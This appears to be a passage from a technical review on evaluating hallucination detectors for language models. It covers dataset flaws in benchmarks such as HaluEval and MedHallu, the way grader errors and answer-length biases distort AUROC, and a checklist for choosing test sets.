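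Villani and colleagues prove that their entropy score detects hallucinations with a probability that approaches 1 as answers get longer. The proof assumes that an answer's token entropies are independent draws from one distribution and that their average is higher in hallucinated answers. These assumptions don't fit a false answer that the model writes with high confidence, or a long biography with one false date, where most tokens belong to true claims.

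Scoring each claim separately avoids the averaging. The simplest method is to count how many other sampled answers contain the claim, but this gives optional details low scores. If two of ten biographies mention a person's first job, the other eight may have left it out.

One version of SelfCheckGPT reduces this problem by counting contradictions instead of omissions. Farquhar and colleagues reduced it by asking the model questions about each claim, but a false claim still gets low uncertainty if the model answers every question with the same falsehood. Errors can also spread from one claim to the next. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may give consistent answers about the wrong person's birthplace, education and career.

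## Choosing the questions to test on

A detector's score depends partly on the questions in the test. Questions about obscure birthdays mostly produce guesses that change from run to run, while questions about popular misconceptions produce errors that a model repeats. The dataset also determines how long the reference answers are and, in some cases, who wrote the answers the detector judges.

### Common question sets

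| Dataset | Source of the questions | Size | Typical reference | Accepted answers | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia enthusiasts | 95,000 | name or short phrase | 16 aliases on average | available, usually left out |
| NQ-Open | Google searches | 3,610 in the test set | up to five words | one or a few | none |
| SQuAD | people reading a Wikipedia paragraph | 107,785 | words from the paragraph | about three | yes, sometimes left out |
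| CoQA | conversations about a passage | 127,000 | a few words | one to four | yes |
| BioASQ | biomedical experts | grows every year | name, list or yes/no | varies widely | available, sometimes left out |
| TruthfulQA | researchers | 817 | often a sentence | several right, several wrong | none |
| HotpotQA | people combining Wikipedia articles | 113,000 | name, date or yes/no | one | yes |
| SimpleQA | people hired to write hard questions | 4,326 | name, number or date | one | none |
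| SimpleQA Verified | a filtered part of SimpleQA | 1,000 | name, number or date | one | none |

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about six documents per question as evidence. Friel and Sanyal (2023) note in *ChainPoll* that recent work tends to leave these out, so the model has to answer from memory. The aliases come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, according to *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017).

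Leaving out the passage is riskier with SQuAD and CoQA, because people wrote those questions about a particular text. Without its passage, a question like "What did the committee decide?" has no definite answer, so a model's answers will vary because of the missing context rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that HotpotQA marks the sentences in its passages that support each answer. These marks make answers easier to check.

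The second version of SQuAD, which Li and colleagues use in OpenHalDet, adds questions that the passage can't answer. A model should decline to answer these, so a grader that counts every abstention as a hallucination would mark correct responses wrong.

### One- and two-word references

Short reference answers make it tempting to grade by word overlap. People usually agree on whether "Portugal" is right, and if the model also answers in one word, exact match, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L all give the same score.

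Even two-word references cause problems, because a two-word answer needs only one matching word to get an F1 of 0.5. If the reference is "Michael Jordan", the answer "Michael Jackson" passes a threshold of "at least 0.5". TriviaQA's aliases let some correct answers pass when they are worded differently, but each alias also gives wrong answers another chance to match by accident.

### Ready-made right and wrong answers

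With the datasets in the table, the tested model normally writes its own answer and a grader labels it. HaluEval and MedHallu instead supply a correct and a false answer to each question, so no grading is needed.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part of *HaluEval* from 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They told ChatGPT to write plausible but false answers. It wrote two for each question and then picked the more convincing one. In the prompt's example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

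The prompt limited false answers to about five words more than the right one, which is still a large difference when the right answer has two words. Friel and Sanyal, whose company sells hallucination detection, found that false answers averaged 66 characters and right ones 14. About 90 per cent of the right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5 per cent of the false ones. A rule based only on length, which flags every answer of 25 characters or more, would catch about 95 per cent of the false answers and wrongly flag about 10 per cent of the right ones. Its AUROC would be (0.95 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.93.

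Newer sets can have the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that in a collection of 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents, the false answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The difference in length isn't always an artefact, since Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral's own wrong answers also tended to be longer. But a complicated detector should at least identify false answers better than a character count does.

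For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a set based on medical research abstracts. To control for length, they had Qwen2.5-14B write false answers within 10 per cent of the right answer's length. They normally kept a false answer only if it fooled at least one of three other models.

MedHallu's labels are a bigger worry. About 76 per cent of the answers labelled as hallucinated belong to a category called misinterpretation of the question. In the paper's example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the "hallucinated" answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function and collagen synthesis. This is true but doesn't answer the question. The example for another category is "Penicillin kills bacteria", in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Neither answer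 is hallucinated if the criterion is factual correctness, so a detector that rightly accepts them is marked wrong.

HaluEval also has 5,000 general queries with ChatGPT's natural replies and human labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues sampled three replies to each query in a larger set and kept the queries whose replies differed most. This is an efficient way to find hallucinations, but it tends to leave out errors that a model repeats across replies, which are also the errors that sampling-based detection misses.

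### Uncertainty about another author's text

Suppose a model gives "60" a probability of 0.95 after the words "U.S. Highway", and "70" a probability of 0.01. If the model answers the question itself, it will almost always be right, so there will be few errors to detect. If a researcher instead gives it ChatGPT's false answer to score, the low probability of "70" can reveal the error. This second test measures whether the model can detect errors in text it didn't write, not whether it can detect its own, which is usually harder because the model gave those errors enough probability to generate them.

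Friel and Sanyal saw this effect on SummEval, a set of news summaries written by older, weaker models. Perplexity did well there when a stronger model calculated it, but the advantage disappeared when the same strong model both wrote and scored the text.

Sampling methods have a different problem because semantic entropy is calculated for each question, not each answer. The right and the false answer to one question therefore get the same score. In a test set made of such pairs, every score occurs equally often among right and false answers, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This would be true even if semantic entropy predicted the model's own errors perfectly.

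HaluEval's questions are still useful. Deng and colleagues give the model only the passage and question, let it write its own answer, and use the ready-made false answer to help grade it.

### The PARALLAX comparison

In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that flaws in the datasets explain much of the field's reported progress. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added a text-similarity baseline, which compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference and uses no information from inside a model.

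These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal questions | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT (trained probe) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
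| HaloScope (no labels) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA uses the activations at one layer. DRIFT, the researchers' own method, uses the differences between layers.

The case against HaluEval is convincing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe prompts for the first four datasets that contain both the right and the false answer. With these prompts, the text baseline beat nearly every detector on HaluEval. The published formula gives one number per pair of answers, so it isn't clear how the baseline ranks the two answers within a pair. But the length gap also supports the case against HaluEval, as does a more direct test. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

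The results for the last two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, deserve less weight. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe both as sets where the tested model writes freely, but *RAGTruth* (2024) consists of nearly 18,000 existing answers based on supplied documents, with word-level human labels. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models that wrote them, and none is among PARALLAX's twelve. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues assembled HaluBench in *Lynx* (2024). About 10,000 of its roughly 15,000 items come from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth. For the remaining 4,000, the researchers drew on four other question sets and had GPT-4o make half of the answers false.

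HaluBench comes with labeled answers, some of which GPT-4o altered. If Llama 3.3 70B wrote new answers, those labels don't apply to them. If it was given the existing answers instead, the detectors measured how it responded to text it hadn't written. Sampling methods were unlikely to work on HaluBench, because a model's uncertainty about a question doesn't show whether GPT-4o altered the answer.

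Probes did much better there, with an average AUROC of 0.88 over the twelve models. Some of this may come from wording, since the text baseline reached 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere reports about 0.50 for it. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, while probes trained on the other four datasets scored at most 0.59, as expected if most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. The claim that methods without labels stay near chance is too strong, since several reached 0.67.

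Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table shows two exceptions, activation variance at 0.78 and a probe called PRISM at 0.39. The RAGTruth scores also come from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, the only one on which they tested all the methods. They tested the other eleven models with four methods, and only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

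The test sample was also small, since an 80/20 split of 500 RAGTruth answers leaves about 100 for testing. A detector that guesses would score between roughly 0.38 and 0.62 in 95 per cent of tests that size. Even with all 500 answers, the range would be about 0.45 to 0.55, so the difference between DRIFT's 0.47 and SelfCheckGPT's 0.54 is little evidence that one is better than the other.

### TRIVIA+ and its criteria

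Other detectors do find RAGTruth's errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Wenbo Chen and colleagues test two detectors on RAGTruth's question-answering part and report an AUROC of 0.83 for a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.87 for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Both detectors read the passage, which matters because RAGTruth's labels concern faithfulness to it, and a model can be justifiably confident in a true fact that the passage doesn't mention.

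The same researchers propose seven criteria for a good benchmark:

1. Models produced the hallucinations naturally, not on request.
2. People checked the test labels.
3. The passages are long.
4. The training labels include realistic errors, as they would in practice.
5. The hallucinations include both contradictions of the passage and claims it doesn't mention.
6. The answers come from several models.
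7. The questions cover several subject areas.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks examined meets all seven criteria. The first criterion makes a large difference. The fine-tuned Mistral had an F1 of 0.996 for detecting HaluEval's false answers, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth.

Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has passages of up to 94,000 characters. They had a large commercial model answer questions from five datasets and kept only the questions where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. Two smaller models then answered the same questions, and up to six annotators labelled each answer sentence by sentence. The annotators found 1,123 of the 3,224 answers unfaithful.

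The filter also tests ROUGE. Every usual threshold would have rejected all 1,006 of the commercial model's answers, but the annotators found only 18.4 per cent of them unfaithful. The filter probably also excludes errors that share many words with the reference, such as "23 episodes". Detectors did about equally well on answers with ROUGE scores above and below 0.01, but that comparison doesn't cover scores above 0.1.

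They also compared detectors on correct and faulty test labels. F1 here combines the precision and recall of each detector's flags:

| Detector | Human labels | Labels from an LLM judge | 15% of human labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

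The judge with examples led SelfCheckGPT by less than 2 points when the labels came from humans, but by almost 17 when they came from another judge. Both judges started from the same prompt, so they tended to make the same mistakes, which counted as correct in the test. Random errors, by contrast, lowered every score.

### Wrong and outdated references

Even human-written reference answers can be wrong. Friel and Sanyal had GPT-4 check answers to NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. It marked 8 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 12 per cent of the reference answers as hallucinated. Many of the questions had no answer in the story summaries that came with them.

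Reference answers also go out of date. If a reference from 2018 names Theresa May as British prime minister, both an overlap grader and a judge that relies on the reference will mark the current name wrong. A model that gives the current name will probably do so with high confidence, so the evaluation will count a correct answer as a hallucination that the uncertainty detector missed.

Wei and colleagues reduced this risk in SimpleQA by asking for questions whose answers don't change over time, but estimated that about 3 per cent of the set had errors. Google researchers later made SimpleQA Verified, removing duplicates and questions with doubtful references.

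Wrong reference answers matter more when the model is strong. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and 3 per cent of the reference answers are wrong. The grader would reject about 28 correct answers along with the 50 real errors, so more than a third of the answers labelled as hallucinations would be correct.

### Questions seen in training

TriviaQA and SQuAD have been online for about a decade, so a model may have been trained on their questions and listed answers. Models give memorised text unusually high probability, so these answers would be easy to tell apart from wrong ones, and a detector that relies on probability would score better than on new questions. Friel and Sanyal noticed a similar effect in SelfCheckGPT's biographies, where some of the accurate passages were word-for-word copies of Wikipedia pages.

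Models also learn common facts without seeing the test. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, from 2023, notes that benchmark designers therefore focus on rare facts and on questions that invite false beliefs. SimpleQA focuses on rare facts, and GPT-4o answered only 38 per cent of its questions correctly in 2024.

If the questions are too easy, the model makes too few errors to test a detector. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 4.4 per cent of GPT-4's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 51.2 per cent of Llama 2 7B's. With about 960 answers per model, that is roughly 42 hallucinated answers for GPT-4 and 490 for Llama. An AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for Llama. Current models are stronger than GPT-4, so testing a detector on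 their answers may require harder questions or many more questions.

### A checklist for choosing a set

1. Choose the criterion first. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ suit faithfulness to a passage, while SimpleQA Verified suits factual correctness.
2. Have the tested model write its own answers, and label those answers.
3. Score the same answers by length alone. If this comes within 0.05 AUROC of the detector, use another set.
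4. Include rare facts and common misconceptions, and report the results separately.
5. Run a pilot to estimate the error rate, and aim for at least 100 wrong answers. At GPT-4's rate on RAGTruth, that takes about 2,300 questions.
6. Look up a sample of the answers marked wrong, to find bad or outdated references.
7. When training a probe, keep all answers to one question on the same side of the split between training and test data.
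8. Add some questions about events after the model's training data ends, with a passage if the model needs one, and check whether the detector still works.

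## How grading errors distort a detector's measured performance

How a grader's errors affect a detector's AUROC depends on what causes the errors. Random errors narrow the gap between good and bad detectors but should not change their ranking. If the errors depend on something that also affects a detector's scores, such as answer length, a useless detector can outrank a good one.

### Random errors

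Suppose a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the grader mislabels a random share p of each. AUROC compares an answer marked right with an answer marked wrong. Each mark is correct with probability 1 − p, which gives four kinds of pairs. A is the detector's true AUROC:

| Answer marked right is really | Answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked wrong has the higher score |
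|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − p)² | A |
| right | right | p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | p² | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues use:

measured AUROC = (1 − p)²A + p(1 − p) + p²(1 − A) = p + (1 − 2p)A.

If the grader mislabels 20 per cent of the answers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.62. The better detector still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The random variation from testing on a limited number of answers doesn't shrink, so telling the two detectors apart as reliably as before takes nearly three times as many answers.

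Santilli and colleagues derive a version that also works when the classes are unequal. If a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

The detectors keep the same ranking as long as a + b is more than 1. The paper calls the measured AUROC "noisy but *unbiased*" in this case, which is true of the ranking, but every score is biased towards 0.5.

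Random grading errors lower a detector's measured AUROC more when the model is usually right. If a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a grader that mislabels 10 per cent of each will mark 90 right answers and 90 wrong answers as wrong, so only half of the answers marked wrong are actually wrong. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to score 0.65, compared with 0.74 if right and wrong answers were equally common.

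Ilia and Aziz found that grading errors lowered the best detectors' scores most. They ranked seven detectors by their AUROC with human labels, then measured them again with automatic graders. The middle detector's AUROC fell somewhat less than the best one's, and the worst detector's barely changed or even seemed to improve. Random errors would produce most of this pattern, since they barely lower a score that is already near 0.5. But the least accurate graders also moved the worst detector up to between second and fourth place, which random errors alone shouldn't do if there are enough answers.

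### When grader and detector both react to length

Now take eight answers, four right and four wrong, with two long answers in each group. The grader is correct about every short answer but marks every long one wrong, as ROUGE-L tends to do when the reference is short. The table compares a detector that measures only length with one that recognises every wrong answer:

| Two answers of each kind | Grader's label | Score from the length detector | Score from the perfect detector |
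|---|---|---|---|
| short and right | right | low | low |
| short and wrong | wrong | low | high |
| long and right | wrong | high | low |
| long and wrong | wrong | high | high |

With correct labels, the length detector has an AUROC of 0.50, because long answers are equally common among the right and wrong ones. The grader, however, marks two answers right and six wrong, which makes 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Judged by the grader's labels, the length detector correctly orders the 8 pairs that include a long answer and ties on the other 4. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (8 + 2)/12, or 0.83.

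The perfect detector also gets 0.83, down from 1.00, because it ties on the 4 pairs that include a long right answer. Both answers in those pairs are right, so it gives them the same low score. Two wrong labels out of eight are enough to make a useless detector look as good as a perfect one. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.75 would get about 0.67 and rank below the useless one.

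Shared errors can also lower a detector's measured AUROC. In this example, the AUROC of a detector that gives long answers less uncertainty would fall from 0.50 to 0.17. Santilli and colleagues prove that the measured AUROC is too high when answers the detector rates as safe are more likely to be wrongly marked right and answers it rates as risky are more likely to be wrongly marked wrong, and too low when the errors run the other way. The size of this distortion depends on the detector, so the ranking of detectors can change no matter how many answers the test has.

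Length is only one possible cause. Unusual wording, as in the earlier paraphrase about fado, could also affect both the grader and the detector.

### How the grader changes the ranking

Santilli and colleagues measured the effect by testing eight detectors with seven graders, changing only the grader between comparisons. Four language models with about 7 billion parameters each answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Changing the grader altered both the detectors' scores and their ranking. The results for sequence probability, perplexity and probes changed the most.

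A detector based on sequence probability rates long answers as more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1 marks many of these answers wrong, so the detector scores higher for flagging them, even when the grade is a mistake. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this inflated sequence probability's ranking in a 2023 comparison of detectors by Fadeeva and colleagues.

Four people labeled 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B to help determine which graders to trust, with 150 answers each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge, and accepted extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction.

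AlignScore, the model trained to score how well one text supports another, and an LLM judge based on Qwen2.5 72B agreed best with people. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. These three graders also ranked the detectors more consistently than the others. At some thresholds, the other graders gave nearly every answer the same label, and their agreement with people dropped to zero.

The researchers also tested answer length, measured in tokens or characters, as a detector. Length was competitive with real detectors when an overlap score or an embedding-based grader supplied the labels, but it ranked last when an LLM judge or AlignScore did. This is strong evidence that the rankings changed because answer length affected both the labels and the detectors' scores, as well as because of random grading errors. The human labels cover only single-sentence answers from one model, so the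 best grader could differ for other kinds of answers.

### Picking a favourable grader

A researcher with a new detector can choose among many graders, thresholds and judge prompts. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a detector could gain if its developers always picked the most favourable combination. They counted how often each detector ranked among the top three, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with the grader that suited it best:

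| Detector | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

Perplexity went from rarely being among the best detectors to being among them almost half the time, although the answers and the perplexities were the same. A developer could produce a similar effect without intending to mislead anyone, by trying three thresholds and reporting the one that gives the clearest result.

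Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend keeping the detector's scores fixed, computing a separate AUROC with each of several judges, and averaging the AUROCs. Their judges included Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models, with two prompts and two temperatures. Running the same judge again can also change a label, because the judge samples its verdict.

With one judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04. This means a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is as large as many of the differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten brought little further benefit. The judging cost about 40 dollars for all the experiments.

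The halving of the standard deviation is less informative than it looks because it was estimated by drawing repeatedly from the same 14 judge results, and the average of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. Averaging reduces the luck involved in picking one judge, but it doesn't remove an error that all the judges make.

Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used coding problems with automated tests and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules such as a required number of words. On COLLIE, they also compared judge models with the exact checks, and only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked detectors at all similarly. The prompt needed adapting because judges are usually asked whether an answer means the same as the reference, and a text can satisfy every COLLIE rule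 while meaning something completely different.

### Old detectors with new labels

Janiak and colleagues scored existing detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o mini, which agreed better with their human annotators. The AUROC of perplexity for Mistral on NQ-Open was 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the GPT-4o mini labels.

The paper describes this as a drop of 45.9 per cent, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score. Measured from the starting score, the drop is 31 per cent. Neither percentage accounts for the fact that guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

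These are the averages over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA when the prompt contained no example answers:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Entropy without clustering, adjusted for length | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
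| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

Effective rank measures how many directions a model's activations spread over. Janiak and colleagues adapted it as a new detector, and it looked promising when answers were graded with ROUGE-L. They now present it as an example of how a poor grader can mislead researchers developing a method.

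Answer length beat every real detector on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy came first on both with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy's score changed less than most other detectors' scores, though it still lost 0.07 on Mistral.

On TriviaQA with Llama, however, better labels raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832 and that of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. Two effects could explain this. A length bias shared by the grader and the detector inflates the detector's score, while grading errors unrelated to the detector pull it towards 0.5. Better labels remove both effects, so a score can rise or fall.

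*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports another small rise in AUROC, on 790 questions from TruthfulQA. Replacing word-overlap labels with those of a small Llama judge raised the share of answers marked correct from 25.9 to 54.6 per cent, and one detector's AUROC rose from 0.571 to 0.599. The 95 per cent intervals for the two AUROCs overlap widely, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

### A puzzle in the Mistral results

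Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity tended to be lower for Mistral's longer answers, with a correlation of −0.42. A perplexity-based detector treats low perplexity as a sign that an answer is correct, but ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong. Grading with ROUGE-L should therefore have made perplexity look like a worse detector than it was.

None of the detectors in the paper has an AUROC below 0.5, although several are very close to it. The researchers may have reversed any detector that did worse than guessing. The PR-AUC for the same test also supports this explanation. ROUGE-L marked 92 per cent of these answers as hallucinated, so even the worst possible ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.78 for detecting hallucinations. The paper reports 0.664, which is possible only if the calculation treated the correct answers as the target.

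If the researchers did reverse perplexity, its AUROC in the normal direction would be 0.148 with ROUGE-L and 0.416 with the judge. ROUGE-L would still have exaggerated how strongly perplexity is related to correctness, but flagging Mistral's high-perplexity answers, as the method prescribes, would have been worse than guessing.

The paper also reports larger drops in PR-AUC than in AUROC, but these come partly from a change in the share of answers graded wrong. Random guessing has a PR-AUC equal to that share, which for Mistral on NQ-Open is 0.922 with ROUGE-L and 0.610 with the judge. Semantic entropy's PR-AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.725, but its lead over guessing grew from 0.034 to 0.115.

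Adding five example answers to the prompt brought the two sets of labels closer together for Llama, whose average AUROC for perplexity was 0.783 with ROUGE-L and 0.784 with the judge. For Mistral, the two averages remained far apart, at 0.777 and 0.635. Examples that teach a model to answer briefly can therefore make overlap labels adequate for one model and leave them misleading for another.

### The repetition test

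To show that the way an answer is written can change a detector's score, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any facts. The AUROC rose each time:

| Dataset | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

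The paper does not name the detector, though the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA are the same as perplexity's. The arithmetic of ROUGE-L suggests why the scores rose. With "Portugal" as the reference, repetition has this effect on two correct answers:

| Answer | ROUGE-L, original | Repeated once | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| It is Portugal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

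With a threshold of 0.3, "It is Portugal" is marked wrong if it is repeated once, while "Portugal" still passes after four repetitions. As the repetitions increase, fewer answers pass, and those that do are nearly identical to the reference. A detector that responds to length can easily separate these short answers from the rest. An AUROC of 0.964 would then reflect how well the detector recognises very short answers, which does not help it find false ones.

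### Is length a useful detector?

Janiak and colleagues conclude that answer length can compete with complicated detectors even when a judge supplies the labels, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it came last. Their tests differed in several ways:

| | Janiak and colleagues | Santilli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | answer "as briefly as possible" | answer in a "single brief but complete sentence" |
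| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, two versions of Mistral 7B |
| SQuAD questions | without the passage | with the passage |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B |
| Length measures | one answer, and the average and spread over ten samples | one answer, in tokens or characters |

How well an answer's length predicts whether it is correct probably depends most on the instruction given to the model. A model told to be brief can give just a name when it is right and a longer explanation when it is wrong. If every answer has to be a complete sentence, the lengths vary less and are less useful for predicting correctness.

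Another experiment by Janiak and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave Mistral the same questions with different instructions and compared the lengths of right and wrong answers:

| Instruction | Average length, right answers | Average length, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| No instruction about length | 104.2 | 140.7 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196.9 | 197.1 |

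Wrong answers were more than twice as long as right ones with the brief instruction. This difference disappeared with the detailed instruction, where length would have been almost useless as a detector.

*HalluCXR* (2026) found the same pattern in models that interpret chest X-rays. Reply length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but only 0.449 for targeted questions, where replies were uniformly short.

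The disagreement is also smaller than the two conclusions suggest. When the prompt included examples and the judge graded the answers, length was competitive for one of the two models. The average length of Mistral's samples had an AUROC of 0.713, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the length of the main answer had an AUROC of 0.671, far behind perplexity at 0.784 and ahead of only one of the real detectors. The results of Ielanskyi and colleagues also fall between the two conclusions. Answer length made the top three in 31 per cent of their tests with judges, more often than perplexity or P(True).

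Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, which could have made length look like a better detector in their tests, because a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". But refusals can't explain the Mistral results, because length worked best on TriviaQA, where Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

Length can also be a real warning sign, because longer answers contain more claims that might be false. In one dataset studied by Agnimo and colleagues, the hallucination rate for one model rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth of answers to 85 per cent in the longest. Difficult questions may cause both the length and the errors. When Janiak and colleagues rewrote trivia questions to make them vaguer, Mistral's right and wrong answers both got longer, and its accuracy fell from 66 to 56 per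 cent.

### Separating length from correctness

If wrong answers tend to be longer, even a perfect detector will on average give longer answers higher scores, so a correlation with length isn't necessarily a flaw. Janiak and colleagues report correlations with length of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral for EigenScore, and 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral for semantic entropy. These figures alone don't show how much of each detector's success depends on length.

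*The First Token Knows* (2026) tests this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely confidence and length are related after accounting for whether each answer is correct. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation between the paper's confidence score and answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Controlling for correctness reduced it to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, the correlation after controlling for correctness was still −0.17 for Mistral and −0.18 for Llama, so correctness didn't fully explain the link between the score and length. The calculation needs reliable labels, because using ROUGE-L's labels would build its bias toward short answers into the check.

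Another method is to compute AUROC separately for answers of similar length. In the example with eight answers, the length detector's AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.50 when only the short answers are included. AUROC can't be calculated for the long answers because the grader marked all of them wrong, which is also a sign of a problem. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its test set into four groups by length and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 for its detector within those groups, so length can't account for that result.

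A simpler precaution, which Villani and colleagues take, is to report length as a baseline next to the other detectors.

### Errors shared by an LLM judge and a detector

LLM judges are less affected by length than ROUGE-L is, but they also make errors, and detectors that use a language model may make the same ones. P(True), the entailment test in semantic entropy and prompts that ask a model to spot false claims all use a model this way. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as the judge and in the detector could inflate the detector's score.

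In another example with four right and four wrong answers, one of the wrong answers repeats a common misconception, and the judge marks it right. The detector is based on the same model as the judge and shares this error, so it gives that answer the lowest uncertainty of all, but it ranks the other seven perfectly. Its true AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75, because it gives the misconception lower uncertainty than all four right answers. With the judge's labels, the misconception counts as right, so the detector's measured AUROC is 1.00.

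A better detector that gives all four wrong answers the same high score has a true AUROC of 1.00. With the judge's labels, 12 of its 15 pairs are in order and 3 are tied, so its measured AUROC is 0.90. The judge's one wrong verdict out of eight has reversed the ranking of the two detectors.

Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors. That is reasonable for simple trivia, but less so when a detector and a judge start from the same prompt, as in the TRIVIA+ experiment. Shared biases about style could have a similar effect. For example, a judge's grades and a model's stated confidence might both be higher for assertively worded answers, and this bias would be harder to notice than one towards short answers.

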